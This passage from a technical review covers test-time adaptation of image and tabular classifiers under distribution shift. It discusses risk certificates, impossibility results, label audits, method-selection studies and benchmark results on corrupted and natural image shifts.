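This result confirms the algebra but is only weak evidence of practical value. The improvement was 0.576, much larger than the allowances for error, which totaled about 0.085 in the simplified calculation.

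The team also tested problems with eight possible inputs, using updates learned from data. Updates with excess risks of −0.800 and −0.401 passed in every repetition, but the certificate missed an improvement of 0.098. That is a large gain compared with the 2.9 percentage points that the ageing camera gained from adaptation with 10% noisy images. A certificate misses a gain when its allowances total more than the gain. These allowances tend to grow with the number of possible inputs because each input has fewer labels.

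More realistic tests used Covertype, a public dataset for predicting the type of forest on a patch of land from map data such as elevation and soil. Some tests involved a geographic shift, in which the target data came from different places than the source data. The certificate rejected every update. Deploying the updates without a check would have raised risk by up to 2.75 percentage points in the comparisons the team had specified in advance, and by up to 5.66 points in an exploratory stress test.

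These figures show that unchecked adaptation can do harm on ordinary tabular data. They are weaker evidence about the certificate, because a rule that refused every update without looking at any data would have had the same results. The exploratory figure also deserves less weight, since researchers can keep trying settings until one produces a large effect.

For photographs, Ariq and colleagues quantised the features of images from CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, a similar benchmark with 1,000 classes. That is, they grouped images with similar features into a limited number of cells, so that each cell could serve as one possible input. They describe the result as "structurally vacuous" and report it only as a limitation.

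A certificate of this kind can be vacuous no matter how much data the operator has. The label probabilities within a cell can change even when no image's correct label does, as with the two kinds of rash that shared the same features. If the operator can't bound such changes, the candidate might be wrong and the baseline right on every image where they disagree. If they disagree on 12% of the target images, the bound would then be +0.12, and the rule would reject the update.

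### Earlier bounds for neural networks

Bounds of this type had failed on neural networks before. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, surveyed 25 bounds on a model's risk in a new (target) domain. Many contained a quantity that requires target labels, and others were impractical to compute for neural networks. Under covariate shift and overlap (every input possible in the target is also possible in the source), only three bounds did not also require assuming that some quantity is small.

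They then tested four PAC-Bayes bounds, one of which used the MMD in much the same way as Ariq's first version. The tasks were to classify handwritten digits and chest X-rays from mixtures of two datasets. The mixtures satisfied both assumptions by design, and no input was more than about 11 times as common in the target as in the source. Even in these favourable conditions, all four bounds on the error rate were above 1, so they ruled out no possible error rate.

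The bounds were uninformative mainly because of the complexity term, which grows as training moves a network's parameters away from the prior. Breitholtz and Johansson reduced this term with a data-dependent prior. They trained the network for one pass over part of the source data, centred the prior on the result, continued training on all the source data, and computed the bound from the part that the prior had not used. This kept the final network close to the prior, and some of the bounds became informative. The MMD bound also included the distance between the source and target images, which was large and which training could not reduce because it did not depend on the classifier.

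The tightest bound that needed no target labels used *importance weighting*, which multiplies the loss on each source example by how much more common its input is in the target. Like the directional certificate, this takes account of the direction of the shift. When the share of cases with the light on rises from 20% to 80%, those cases get a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the others get 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The weighted excess risk of "always 1" is then

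0.2 × 4 × (−0.96) + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.96 = −0.576,

which is the target excess risk. The disadvantage is that the complexity term is multiplied by the largest weight. If the light had been on in only 0.1% of source cases, that weight would be 800. The experiments also treated the weights as known exactly, which an operator could not do.

These bounds apply to the risk of one model, whereas the 2026 revision bounds the difference in risk between two. A developer could combine the revision's paired loss with data-dependent priors and importance weights. But this combination would not help with heavily corrupted photographs if the source data contain nothing like them, because no finite weight can make up for missing examples.

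### Auditing with target labels

An operator who can label some target inputs has a much simpler option. They draw n inputs at random from the target, obtain the correct labels, run both models, and average the difference between their losses. With 0-1 loss, each difference is −1, 0 or 1. For K candidates, Hoeffding's inequality gives the audit formula in the preprint by Ariq and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

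Δ(Pₜ) ≤ average difference + √(2 ln(K/δ) / n).

For two candidates at 95% confidence, the allowance is 0.086 with 1,000 labels and 0.027 with 10,000. Ten times as many labels reduce it by a factor of about 3.2. The formula also gives the number of labels at which an observed improvement is just large enough for the bound to fall to zero:

| Observed improvement (points) | Labels needed |
|---|---|
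| 57.6 | 23 |
| 9.8 | 770 |
| 2.75 | 9,800 |
| 1 | 74,000 |

The audit needs no kernel, no norm bound and no overlap between source and target. It also works under conditional shift, because the labels come from the target. In the two-state example, about two dozen target labels could establish what the directional certificate establishes with thousands of source labels and the assumption of covariate shift. However, collecting target labels costs money, and the source labels usually exist already.

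The allowance grows slowly with the number of candidates, K, because K appears only inside a logarithm. With 10,000 labels, going from two candidates to 200 raises the allowance from 0.027 to 0.041. But the developer has to finalize all the candidates before using the audit labels.

Hoeffding's inequality is too loose for small updates because it ignores how often the two models agree. If they disagree on only 5% of inputs, most of the differences in loss are zero, and an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variance, gives an allowance of about 0.009 with 10,000 labels. An operator with that many target labels might still do better to retrain the model on some of them and keep the rest for the audit.

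An audit covers a fixed candidate on one target distribution. A method such as Tent produces a new model after every batch, so the audit result for one model does not apply to the next. The audit's sample size also has to be fixed in advance, whereas Schirmer and colleagues use a sequential alarm whose limit on false alarms holds over the whole stream. However, their alarm detects when the current risk has risen above the source risk, which is not what the audit tests.

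### The price of caution

On Covertype, the certificate avoided every harmful update by rejecting all updates. If 90% of proposed updates reduce the error rate by 5 percentage points and 10% raise it by 2.75, accepting all of them would reduce the error rate by 4.2 points on average, while rejecting all of them would leave it unchanged. A rule this cautious makes sense if a harmful update does far more damage than a missed improvement, as it might in medicine, or if harmful updates are common.

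Keeping the baseline can also be dangerous. When the light is on in 80% of cases, "always 0" has a risk of 0.788, and rejecting "always 1" for lack of evidence leaves "always 0" in use. The accept-or-retain rule requires evidence only for the update, which is reasonable when the baseline still works. If the shift has already ruined the baseline, the operator should consider withdrawing it, but the rule does not include that option.

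Part of the problem is accepting or rejecting each update as a whole. Petrik and colleagues criticise earlier reinforcement learning methods for this, and propose using the new policy where its advantage is large or well established and the old policy everywhere else. For the warning light, that would mean using "always 1" when the light is on and "always 0" when it is off. The combined model is "predict X", with a risk of 0.02.

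The combined model is also easier to certify. With only ten source labels for the light being on, the bound for "always 1" was +0.14, so the rule rejected it. The combined model matches the baseline whenever the light is off, and its bound is 0.786 × (−0.095) ≈ −0.07, so a rule with no margin would accept it. Applying this to photographs would require reliable groups of similar images with enough source labels in each, which the image study did not have.

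## What unlabelled data can and cannot settle

Every certificate in the previous section required either target labels or an assumption about how labels relate to inputs. Ariq and colleagues use a very small example to show why an operator needs one or the other. Suppose every source label is 0 and the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs. The target labels could still all be 0, or they could all be 1, and no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish these cases. Updating a model that always predicts 0 so that it always predicts 1 would make every prediction wrong in the first case and correct in the second.

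Labels rarely all flip, but ruling out such a flip requires an assumption about the labels. Much of the theory is about how strong that assumption has to be.

### Why covariate shift is not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that assuming covariate shift protects a learner much less than it seems to.

In one of their examples, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each classifier has a single threshold, predicting 1 below it and 0 above it. The source inputs are spread evenly over this range. With the example's free parameter set to 0.1, the labels are 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. The best threshold on the source is 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth of the inputs. But the target inputs all lie in that top tenth, so this threshold misclassifies all of them. Re-weighting the source data to resemble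 the target moves the best threshold to 1, which removes all the errors on the target.

If the target labels are 0 instead, the source data and the target inputs are unchanged, but re-weighting now gets every prediction wrong, while ordinary training on the source gets them all right.

This change of labels violates covariate shift, but Ben-David and colleagues construct a version that satisfies it. In the top tenth, they put source inputs only on the odd-numbered points of a fine grid and target inputs only on the even-numbered ones. No target input occurs in the source, so covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are. Any learner's error rates on the two possible targets add up to 100%, so on at least one of them its error rate is 50% or more with a probability of at least one half.

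The grid is contrived, but photographs pose a similar problem, because a new photograph almost never matches a training image pixel for pixel. Assuming covariate shift therefore barely constrains the new photograph's label unless the operator also assumes that similar images have similar labels.

Ben-David and colleagues consider two further assumptions: that the two input distributions are close, and that some classifier of the chosen type does well on both source and target. Earlier work had shown that these two together are enough for learning to succeed. Replacing either one with the covariate shift assumption removes that guarantee. The operator can check without labels whether the input distributions are close, but needs target labels to check whether one classifier does well on both.

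These are worst-case results. They rule out a guarantee, and Ben-David and colleagues themselves say that domain adaptation clearly works in practice.

### Estimating accuracy is no easier

No method can estimate even the frozen model's accuracy on the new inputs under every kind of shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating an arbitrary classifier's accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier. It is possible only if the source distribution, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine the target's label probabilities.

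In the screening example from earlier sections, 1% of people in the source region are ill, and the marker appears in 90% of ill people and 9% of healthy ones. In the new region, 17.1% of people have the marker. The frozen model classifies everyone as healthy, and a proposed update would classify everyone with the marker as ill.

| | If prior shift | If covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | How often ill and healthy people have the marker | How often people with and without the marker are ill |
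| Share of people who are ill | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Error of the frozen model | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Error after the update | 9.1% | 15.6% |

Both columns fit the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target data, but the update helps slightly in one and increases the error about ninefold in the other. As *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* notes, analysts typically have to choose one of the two assumptions. Medical knowledge can guide that choice. Prior shift is more plausible if the marker is a symptom of the disease, and covariate shift is more plausible if the marker is a risk factor such as smoking.

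Real shifts are often easier to handle than the worst cases in the proofs. Garg and colleagues also propose estimating a model's accuracy on the target data by counting the inputs it classifies with high confidence. This estimator was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods across many datasets, although their theorem implies that it must fail on some shifts.

### When the evidence determines the best action

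An operator deciding whether to keep or adapt a model only needs to know which option has the lower risk, not how large either risk is. In an earlier example, the candidate's risk was 0.1 on one possible target and 0.7 on the other, but it beat the baseline on both. The operator could therefore choose it over the baseline without knowing which target was real.

Kartik Jhawar and Lipo Wang turn this into a definition in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, from September 2026. The operator has a fixed menu of *actions*, one of which is to keep the frozen model. A *world* consists of a target distribution, including its labels, and the way the inputs arrive, such as their order and the batch size. The *evidence* is whatever summary of the unlabelled inputs the operator uses to choose, such as the average entropy of the frozen model's predictions. The best action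 is *identifiable* from evidence with distribution Q if

⋂ A\*(θ) ≠ ∅, taken over all worlds θ in Θ(Q),

where Θ(Q) contains every world that would produce Q, and A\*(θ) is the set of actions with the lowest risk in world θ. In other words, at least one action has to be best in every world that fits the evidence.

This definition assumes that Q is known exactly, so it leaves out the problem of having too little data. If the intersection is empty, no selector (a procedure that picks an action from the evidence) can be right in every world.

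Jhawar and Wang then quantify this failure. Suppose two equally likely worlds produce the same evidence, but each has a different, unique best action. Every selector then picks a wrong action at least half the time on average. If a wrong action adds at least Δ to the risk, the average *regret* (the extra risk compared with the best action) is at least Δ/2.

The selector receives evidence from the same distribution in both worlds, so it chooses each action with the same probability in both. If it picks one world's best action with probability p, it picks the other's with probability at most 1 − p. Its chance of being right, averaged over the two worlds, is therefore at most (p + (1 − p))/2 = 1/2.

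The earlier example with three possible inputs is a case of this. The two models and the two worlds are as follows:

| Input | Share | Frozen model | Adapted model | Chance of label 1 in world A | Chance of label 1 in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 45% | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| x₂ | 25% | 0 | 1 | 0.675 | 0.315 |
| x₃ | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |

In world A the frozen model's risk is 0.45 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.675 + 0.30 × 0.1875 = 0.5625. The same calculation gives the other three risks:

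| | Keep | Adapt |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 0.5625 | 0.2500 |
| World B | 0.2100 | 0.5275 |

The wrong choice has a regret of 0.3125 in world A and 0.3175 in world B, so the average regret is at least 0.156. An operator who always keeps the frozen model achieves this minimum, and no selector can do better, even with a larger network or more inputs. An operator who knew the overall frequency of label 1 from other records could tell the worlds apart, because it is 33.75% in world A and 43.5% in world B.

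Two worlds seldom produce exactly the same evidence. The *total variation* distance (TV) between their evidence distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if a selector can always tell them apart. The average error is at least (1 − TV)/2, and the average regret is at least Δ(1 − TV)/2. With a TV of 0.4, any selector has an average error of at least 30%. Jhawar and Wang say that the inequality is classical. They apply it to TTA, where the order of the inputs can change which action is best.

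### When recentring beats keeping the threshold

In the Gaussian model from the discussion of fixable shifts, recentring beats keeping the threshold only beyond a critical shift. To see where that boundary comes from, write each measurement as

X = δ + 2Y + noise,

where the class Y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and δ is an unknown shift. The frozen threshold is 0, recentring uses the mean of n measurements, and the ideal threshold is δ.

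A threshold at a distance t from the ideal one has the error rate

g(t) = ½[Φ(t − 2) + Φ(−t − 2)] ≈ 0.0228 + 0.054t² for small t,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For the frozen classifier, t is simply δ. For the recentred one, t is the error in the batch mean, which has an average square of 5/n. (Each measurement has a variance of 5. The noise contributes 1, and the random mix of classes in the batch contributes 4.) Recentring therefore wins when δ² is greater than about 5/n, or

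|δ| > √(5/n).

For n = 100, the critical shift is about 0.22. The exact formulas of Jhawar and Wang give these values:

| Batch size | Error after recentring | Critical shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.2% | 1.10 |
| 16 | 4.0% | 0.57 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.22 |
| 400 | 2.3% | 0.11 |

With 100 measurements, recentring when nothing has changed raises the error rate from 2.3% to 2.5%. If the measurements have risen by 1, recentring lowers the error rate from 8.0% to 2.5%. An operator who was sure that the only possible change was a shift of this kind could recentre large batches by default. With batches of 4, the same policy would raise the error rate by about 7 percentage points whenever there was no shift.

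The operator has to estimate δ. The standard error of the batch mean is √(5/n), the same as the critical shift, so a shift near that size is hard to distinguish from no shift using that batch alone. But the two options perform almost equally well there, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

### The prior-shift trap

A wrong choice does more harm when the operator mistakes one kind of shift for another. Suppose the mean of the measurements has risen from 0 to 1, and the operator has enough data to know this exactly. Every measurement may have risen by 1, or the class means may have stayed at −2 and 2 while the share of the upper class rose to 75%, which also gives a mean of 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.

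| What happened | Error if the threshold stays at 0 | Error if it moves to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every measurement rose by 1 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| The upper class grew to 75% | 2.3% | 11.9% |

In the second row, the upper class has become three times as common as the other. Recentring puts the threshold only one standard deviation below the upper class's mean and misclassifies 15.9% of that class. An ambiguous measurement is now more likely to come from the upper class, so the best threshold is lower, at about −0.27, where the error rate is 1.9%. Recentring therefore moves the threshold the wrong way, and Jhawar and Wang prove that, with the exact mean, it does so for every change in the class mix.

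If both explanations are equally likely and the operator looks only at the mean, the average regret is at least 2.9 points. In this example, the operator could tell the explanations apart by using the variance or a histogram. The variance is 5 if the measurements rose and 4 if the class mix changed, and the histogram peaks at −1 and 3 in the first case and at −2 and 2 in the second.

But the histogram settles the matter only if there are no other explanations. If the measurements rose by 1 and the classes also swapped places, the histogram would again have peaks at −1 and 3. Keeping the threshold would then give an error rate of 92.0% and recentring it 97.7%, so keeping it would be better, although both would misclassify most cases. How much evidence is enough depends on which explanations the operator is willing to rule out.

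### Predicting which method will work

Some researchers have tried to predict the best action from past experience. *MORPHEUS* (Danilowski, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) chooses a TTA method after running only the frozen model on the target inputs. It computes either the average entropy of the model's predictions or several measurements of the model's internal features. These measurements come from research on *neural collapse*, the tendency of a network's features to cluster tightly around their class average late in training. A regression model then predicts the accuracy each TTA method would reach, and the system applies the method with the highest predicted accuracy.

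Danilowski and colleagues train the regression model on results from running every method on other shifts for which they have labels. They don't use the target labels, but they assume that the relation between features and accuracy on those earlier shifts will hold for the new one.

On ImageNet-C, the frozen model had an average accuracy of 54.7%. MORPHEUS reached 65.1% with entropy and 64.1% with the geometric features. It prevented some severe failures, but always using one method, SPA, gave 65.2%. SPA was the best method on 13 of the 15 corruptions, and choosing the best method for each corruption with hindsight would have given 65.7%, only 0.5 points more than SPA. With so little to gain from selection, the result is weak evidence about how well MORPHEUS selects.

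The same experiment shows that more accurate risk estimates do not always lead to better choices of action. The geometric features predicted accuracy with a typical error of 5.4 points, compared with 8.6 for entropy, but led to slightly worse choices.

### Reordering the same images

MORPHEUS summarises the inputs without regard to their order, but many TTA methods carry their state from batch to batch, so their behaviour can depend strongly on order. Danilowski and colleagues themselves found that DeYO, an entropy-based method, failed catastrophically on some orderings of a set of low-contrast images and not on others.

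Jhawar and Wang compared the frozen model with Tent, DeYO, normalisation re-estimation and ROID, which combines weight averaging with a correction for class frequencies. On CIFAR-100-C, a 100-class version of the corruption benchmark, they built 675 deployments from 15 corruptions, three severities, five arrangements of the data and three random seeds. The frozen model was best in 339 deployments, ROID in 277, Tent in 34 and DeYO in 25. Normalisation re-estimation was never best.

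These included 270 pairs of deployments with the same images, which came in random order in one deployment and in correlated order in the other. The best action differed within 157 of the pairs. The frozen model's predictions do not depend on order, so no summary of them that ignores order could distinguish the two deployments.

Jhawar and Wang built 90 deployments of 2,000 images each from DomainNet-126, which contains photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. Reordering changed the best action in 33 of 36 pairs.

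They then trained selectors on different kinds of evidence and tested each on a corruption or a change of style that it had not seen in training. The table shows average regret in percentage points:

| Evidence | CIFAR-100-C | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always keep the frozen model) | 4.980 | 1.933 |
| MORPHEUS, entropy | 4.135 | 4.886 |
| MORPHEUS, geometric features (two definitions) | 1.170 and 1.358 | not given |
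| Simple order-blind statistics | 1.705 | not given |
| Richer order-blind statistics | 1.247 | 1.933 |
| Changes across successive windows of the stream | 0.312 | 0.034 |

On CIFAR-100-C, the stream-aware selector chose the best action only 76.6% of the time, but each mistake lost only about 1.3 points. It changed its choice in 92.7% of the 82 reordered pairs with what Jhawar and Wang call strong flips. The MORPHEUS selectors never changed theirs, as expected, because the evidence they use does not depend on order.

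On DomainNet-126, a selector using 11 numbers that described how the frozen model's outputs varied between windows was as accurate as one using 2,990. But the best selectors may have learned little more than to recognise a correlated stream. The frozen model was best in all 36 deployments with correlated order, and ROID was best in 48 of the other 54. A rule that kept the frozen model for correlated streams and used ROID otherwise would therefore be right in 84 of 90 cases, or 93.3%, the same accuracy as the best selectors.

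Regret also depended on the selector. With the same stream evidence, a different type of random forest had about ten times the regret on DomainNet-126, at 0.331 points.

Richer evidence did not always help. Jhawar and Wang designed the paired deployments so that order would matter. In another set of CIFAR deployments with a randomised structure, the stream-aware selector had a regret of 0.338 points, compared with 0.210 for MORPHEUS, or 0.293 for MORPHEUS with its geometric features. On DomainNet-126, adding the richer order-blind statistics to the 11 stream numbers did not improve results at three of the window lengths tested, including the one that matched the batch size.

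The best action also depended on batch size. In a subset of the CIFAR deployments, switching from batches of 200 to 20 changed it half the time. The Gaussian model suggests some such dependence, although it describes a much simpler update.

The 157 reversals out of 270 are good evidence that order can determine which action is best, but they do not measure how often this happens outside the laboratory. The experiments also mainly used one family of source models.

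### Running every candidate first

An operator with enough computing power can run all the candidates and compare their outputs. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) used this approach to choose hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that control how far each update moves the model. They point out that researchers often don't report how they chose these settings, and that the settings in a well-known benchmark were chosen using the test labels.

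Cygert and colleagues tried 8 or 16 settings for most methods and compared several ways of picking one. *Consistency* favours settings under which the model gives similar predictions for altered copies of an image. *Neighbourhood density* favours settings under which images with similar features get similar predictions. On CIFAR-100-C, where the frozen model's accuracy was 53.55%, the chosen settings gave these accuracies:

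| Criterion | Tent | EATA | SAR | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | 5.32% | 21.01% | 11.68% | 61.03% |
| Consistency | 59.56% | 58.60% | 48.75% | 59.32% |
| Neighbourhood density | 40.78% | 39.40% | 58.26% | 60.66% |
| Accuracy on source data | 59.93% | 61.78% | 59.47% | 60.66% |
| Accuracy on 100 labelled target images | 59.17% | 61.95% | 59.26% | 60.87% |
| Accuracy on all target labels | 60.16% | 62.44% | 60.01% | 61.28% |

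Choosing hyperparameters by entropy performs very badly for Tent, EATA and SAR because it picks the settings that make them collapse. MEMO is safe under every selection criterion because it resets to the source model after each image.

A criterion usually works better when it differs from the method's own objective. Across the five datasets, consistency worked fairly well for the entropy-based methods, and neighbourhood density worked fairly well for methods that train on consistency. But both pairings became unreliable on harder streams. Only criteria with some supervision, from source data or a few target labels, worked well throughout.

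The two-world theorem also applies when the operator runs the candidates, because their outputs are still computed from the unlabelled inputs. If two worlds produce the same inputs in the same order, every candidate produces the same outputs in both. Running the candidates does let the operator see failures, such as collapse, that the frozen model's outputs do not show.

### What assumptions and a few labels restore

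An assumption helps by ruling out some of the target distributions that fit the data. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that, without a link between source and target, more unlabelled inputs reveal the input distribution but never how labels depend on inputs. Assuming covariate shift, prior shift or a limit on how far the joint distribution has moved can each provide such a link.

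Under covariate shift, if every target input could also occur in the source, an operator can estimate the risk of any fixed model by re-weighting the source examples, as in the previous section. Under prior shift, *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) extends the marker calculation to any classifier. For each pair of classes, the operator uses labelled source data to measure how often the true class is y and the model predicts ŷ, written p(ŷ, y). The share of target inputs that the model assigns to class ŷ is then

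q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ, y) w_y,

where w_y is the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one. With k classes this gives k equations for k unknown weights, which the operator can solve if the equations are independent. The classifier can be inaccurate, as long as it makes the same kinds of mistake within each class as before. In the Gaussian example, this method would move the threshold to about −0.27 if the class mix had changed, but would correct for a change in class frequencies that never happened if the measurements had risen.

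Labels from the target can settle what these assumptions leave open, and sometimes very few are enough. Cygert and colleagues used 100 labelled images in their experiments, which is enough to estimate an accuracy of 60% to within about 10 percentage points. That isn't precise enough to confirm a small improvement, but it easily distinguishes a working model from one with 5% accuracy.

The operator can also use unlabelled data to choose which inputs to label, by finding those on which the frozen and adapted models disagree. In the example with three inputs, these are x₁ and x₂. If worlds A and B are the only possibilities, the operator can pick the right one about 95% of the time by labelling nine cases of x₁ and taking the majority label.

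Ariq and colleagues tested this kind of targeted labelling on a problem where two models disagreed on only 1% of the target inputs. They screened about 200,000 unlabelled inputs to find 2,000 on which the models disagreed, and obtained labels for those. The average margin of error on the label probabilities for such inputs fell from 0.581, which is too wide to be of much use, to 0.032.

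## When adaptation helps and harms image models

Researchers who run benchmarks have the target labels that operators lack, so they can measure whether an update lowered the error rate. Their results from 2025 and 2026 include large gains, small losses and complete failures, sometimes for the same method.

### Gains on corrupted photographs

Adaptation helps most reliably when the corruption is artificial and severe, the batches are large, and each batch holds a random mix of classes. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested this setting on CIFAR-10-C, which has fifteen corruptions at five severities each. They used WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with batch normalisation. For each of the 75 conditions, the network started from its source parameters and received 10,000 images in batches of 200.

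| Severity | Unadapted | Normalisation re-estimation | Tent | Tent's gain (points) | Share of errors Tent removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90% | 90.37% | 90.87% | 3.97 | 30% |
| 2 | 81.34% | 88.33% | 89.12% | 7.78 | 42% |
| 3 | 74.92% | 86.50% | 87.55% | 12.63 | 50% |
| 4 | 67.64% | 83.38% | 84.79% | 17.15 | 53% |
| 5 | 56.49% | 79.56% | 81.42% | 24.93 | 57% |

Tent's average gain was 13.29 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.28 to 16.29. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics alone gained 12.17 points, so the entropy updates added only about one point.

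EATA gained 12.25 points, and its accuracy differed from that of normalisation re-estimation by only 0.09 points on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha conclude that EATA's filters can leave its entropy updates almost inactive. This is probably because their version skips an image if its prediction has a cosine similarity above 0.05 to the running average of earlier predictions. With ten equally common classes, that average is close to 0.1 for each class, and even a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 to it, so the filter would skip nearly every image. With 1,000 classes, the similarity would be about 0.03, which is below the threshold. The result suggests that copying settings between datasets is risky, but it is weak evidence about EATA itself.

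Schneider and colleagues and Wang and colleagues first reported gains of this kind in 2020, for normalisation re-estimation and Tent respectively. The pattern still holds for the convolutional networks they studied. Lim, Hwang and Lee (*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, 2026) ran a ResNet-50 through all fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity, without resetting it between them. The unadapted model classified 18.01% of images correctly, compared with 47.81% for EATA and 48.58% for ROID. A ResNet-50 gets 76.1% right on clean images (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, *Tempora*, 2026), so ROID recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

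### Small losses under mild shifts

Benchmark averages don't show the conditions in which adaptation does harm. Tent lowered accuracy in 6 of the 75 CIFAR-10-C conditions, and the other two methods did so in 7. All of these involved brightness, fog, contrast or defocus blur, mostly at the lowest severities, where the unadapted model's accuracy was already at least 90%. At the mildest brightness change, Tent lowered accuracy by 1.14 points and normalisation re-estimation lowered it by 0.79.

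These losses are small compared with the gains elsewhere. On the most severe impulse noise, Tent raised accuracy from 27.08% to 66.96%. If an operator receives only these two kinds of image, in separate batches, Tent lowers the overall error rate only if more than about 3% of the batches are noisy.

One explanation comes from the theory in Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*. Let ψ be the proxy loss, such as entropy, and let ℓ be the task loss, which requires labels. They assume that near the source parameters the two gradients satisfy

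⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ,

where α measures how well the gradients agree and ζ allows for a systematic bias. At the minimum of the proxy loss, ∇ψ is zero, so ‖∇ℓ‖² can be as large as ζ/α. The task loss may still have a slope there, which means that the parameters with the lowest entropy are not quite the best ones. A model that starts far from the best parameters gains by moving to the low-entropy ones, but a model that starts very close can lose accuracy.

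### Natural shifts and vision-language models

Outside the corruption benchmarks, images differ in ways other than brightness or noise level. A sketch of a dog has different lines and textures from a photograph of one, and images from a new hospital may come from different scanners and patients.

Much of the recent work on such shifts adapts CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no training examples of the classes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, compared more than 20 methods on CLIP with a ViT-B/16 vision transformer. For natural shifts, they used four variants of ImageNet: newly collected photographs, unusually difficult photographs, sketches, and artistic renditions. They also used ten specialised datasets covering subjects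 such as aircraft, flowers and satellite images.

| Method | What it changes | Natural shifts | Corruptions (ImageNet-C) | Specialised datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | Nothing | 57.20% | 25.51% | 63.76% |
| TPT | Text prompt, separately for each image | +2.71 | +0.04 | +1.23 |
| TPS | One offset for each class's text features | +5.81 | +1.92 | +1.41 |
| OnZeta | Running estimates from earlier images | +2.66 | +3.87 | +5.63 |
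| Tent | Normalisation layers | +0.35 | +1.43 | +0.53 |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers | +0.66 | +9.47 | +0.57 |
| BCA | Class statistics from earlier images | +0.36 | −21.58 | −0.58 |

DeYO was the best method on corruptions and gained almost nothing elsewhere. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the role of the normalisation layers, which rescale the network's features. Rescaling can correct for noise and blur, which change an image's low-level statistics, but it does little to make a sketch resemble a photograph. On the specialised datasets, methods that accumulate information from earlier images did best, probably because CLIP lacks detailed knowledge of those classes and a single image cannot supply it.

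BCA, introduced in *Bayesian Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2025), fell to 3.93% on corruptions. The paper reports tests on natural variants of ImageNet and on a set of other datasets, with different settings for each benchmark. Those tests did not include corruptions, so the failure does not refute the paper's results, but an operator who relied on them would have had no warning.

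Some of the gain on natural shifts does not require changing the model. TPT optimises a prompt so that CLIP gives confident predictions over altered copies of an image. ZERO, a simpler method, discards the copies with less confident predictions and takes a vote among the predictions for the rest. It reached 60.93% accuracy on the natural shifts, compared with 59.91% for TPT. In a separate test, increasing TPT from one update step to 20 raised accuracy by about 4 points and took 15 times as long.

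Progress looks slower still when researchers run older and newer methods under the same conditions. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, gave fifteen methods the same prompts, models and image order. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the unadapted model averaged 40.70% accuracy on the natural shifts. TPT (2022) reached 43.83%, and the best later method reached 44.86%.

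Sheng and colleagues also tested seven methods that adapt to one image at a time on SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP but trained with a different loss. Six of the seven beat the unadapted model on natural shifts, but six of the seven did worse than it on the specialised datasets. ZERO, for example, gained 5.10 points on natural shifts and lost 2.48 on the specialised datasets. The effect of another method, DPE, depended on the starting model. On the specialised datasets, it raised accuracy from 55.84% to 57.64% with the standard CLIP, but lowered it from 56.20% to 51.01% with a version whose prompt had already been fine-tuned. Sheng and colleagues also report that higher accuracy often came with less trustworthy behaviour, based on measures such as how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

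The evidence from hospitals is more limited. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) covers medical image segmentation, in which a model outlines organs or lesions. It reports that the label-free signals used to tune the methods fluctuate under shift, and that this makes performance unstable across medical centres.

Gains on natural shifts are not always small. Lim and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on four styles of picture from a 109-class dataset, choosing styles in which the unadapted model classified fewer than half of the images correctly. ROID raised the model's average accuracy from 32.52% to 46.16%. This selection favours adaptation because it leaves out the styles on which the model already worked well.

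### Small, correlated and mixed batches

A method can fail on a shift it normally handles because of how the images arrive. *Adapt in the Wild* lists three situations where this can happen: small batches, class frequencies that are unequal or change over time, and batches that mix several kinds of shift.

Small batches give noisy estimates of the normalisation statistics and noisy gradients, but batches did not have to be very large in the CIFAR-10-C tests. Over six corruptions, the unadapted model averaged 68.51% accuracy. Normalisation re-estimation reached 82.27% with batches of 32 and 83.62% with batches of 512. Tent did slightly better with batches of 128 (85.06%) than with batches of 512 (84.77%), possibly because larger batches mean fewer updates for the same number of images. Guha Majumdar and Saha did not vary batch size and number of updates separately.

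These images were in random order. Consecutive video frames resemble each other, so a batch of them contains less information than its size suggests. Zhou and colleagues derive an effective batch size for such streams,

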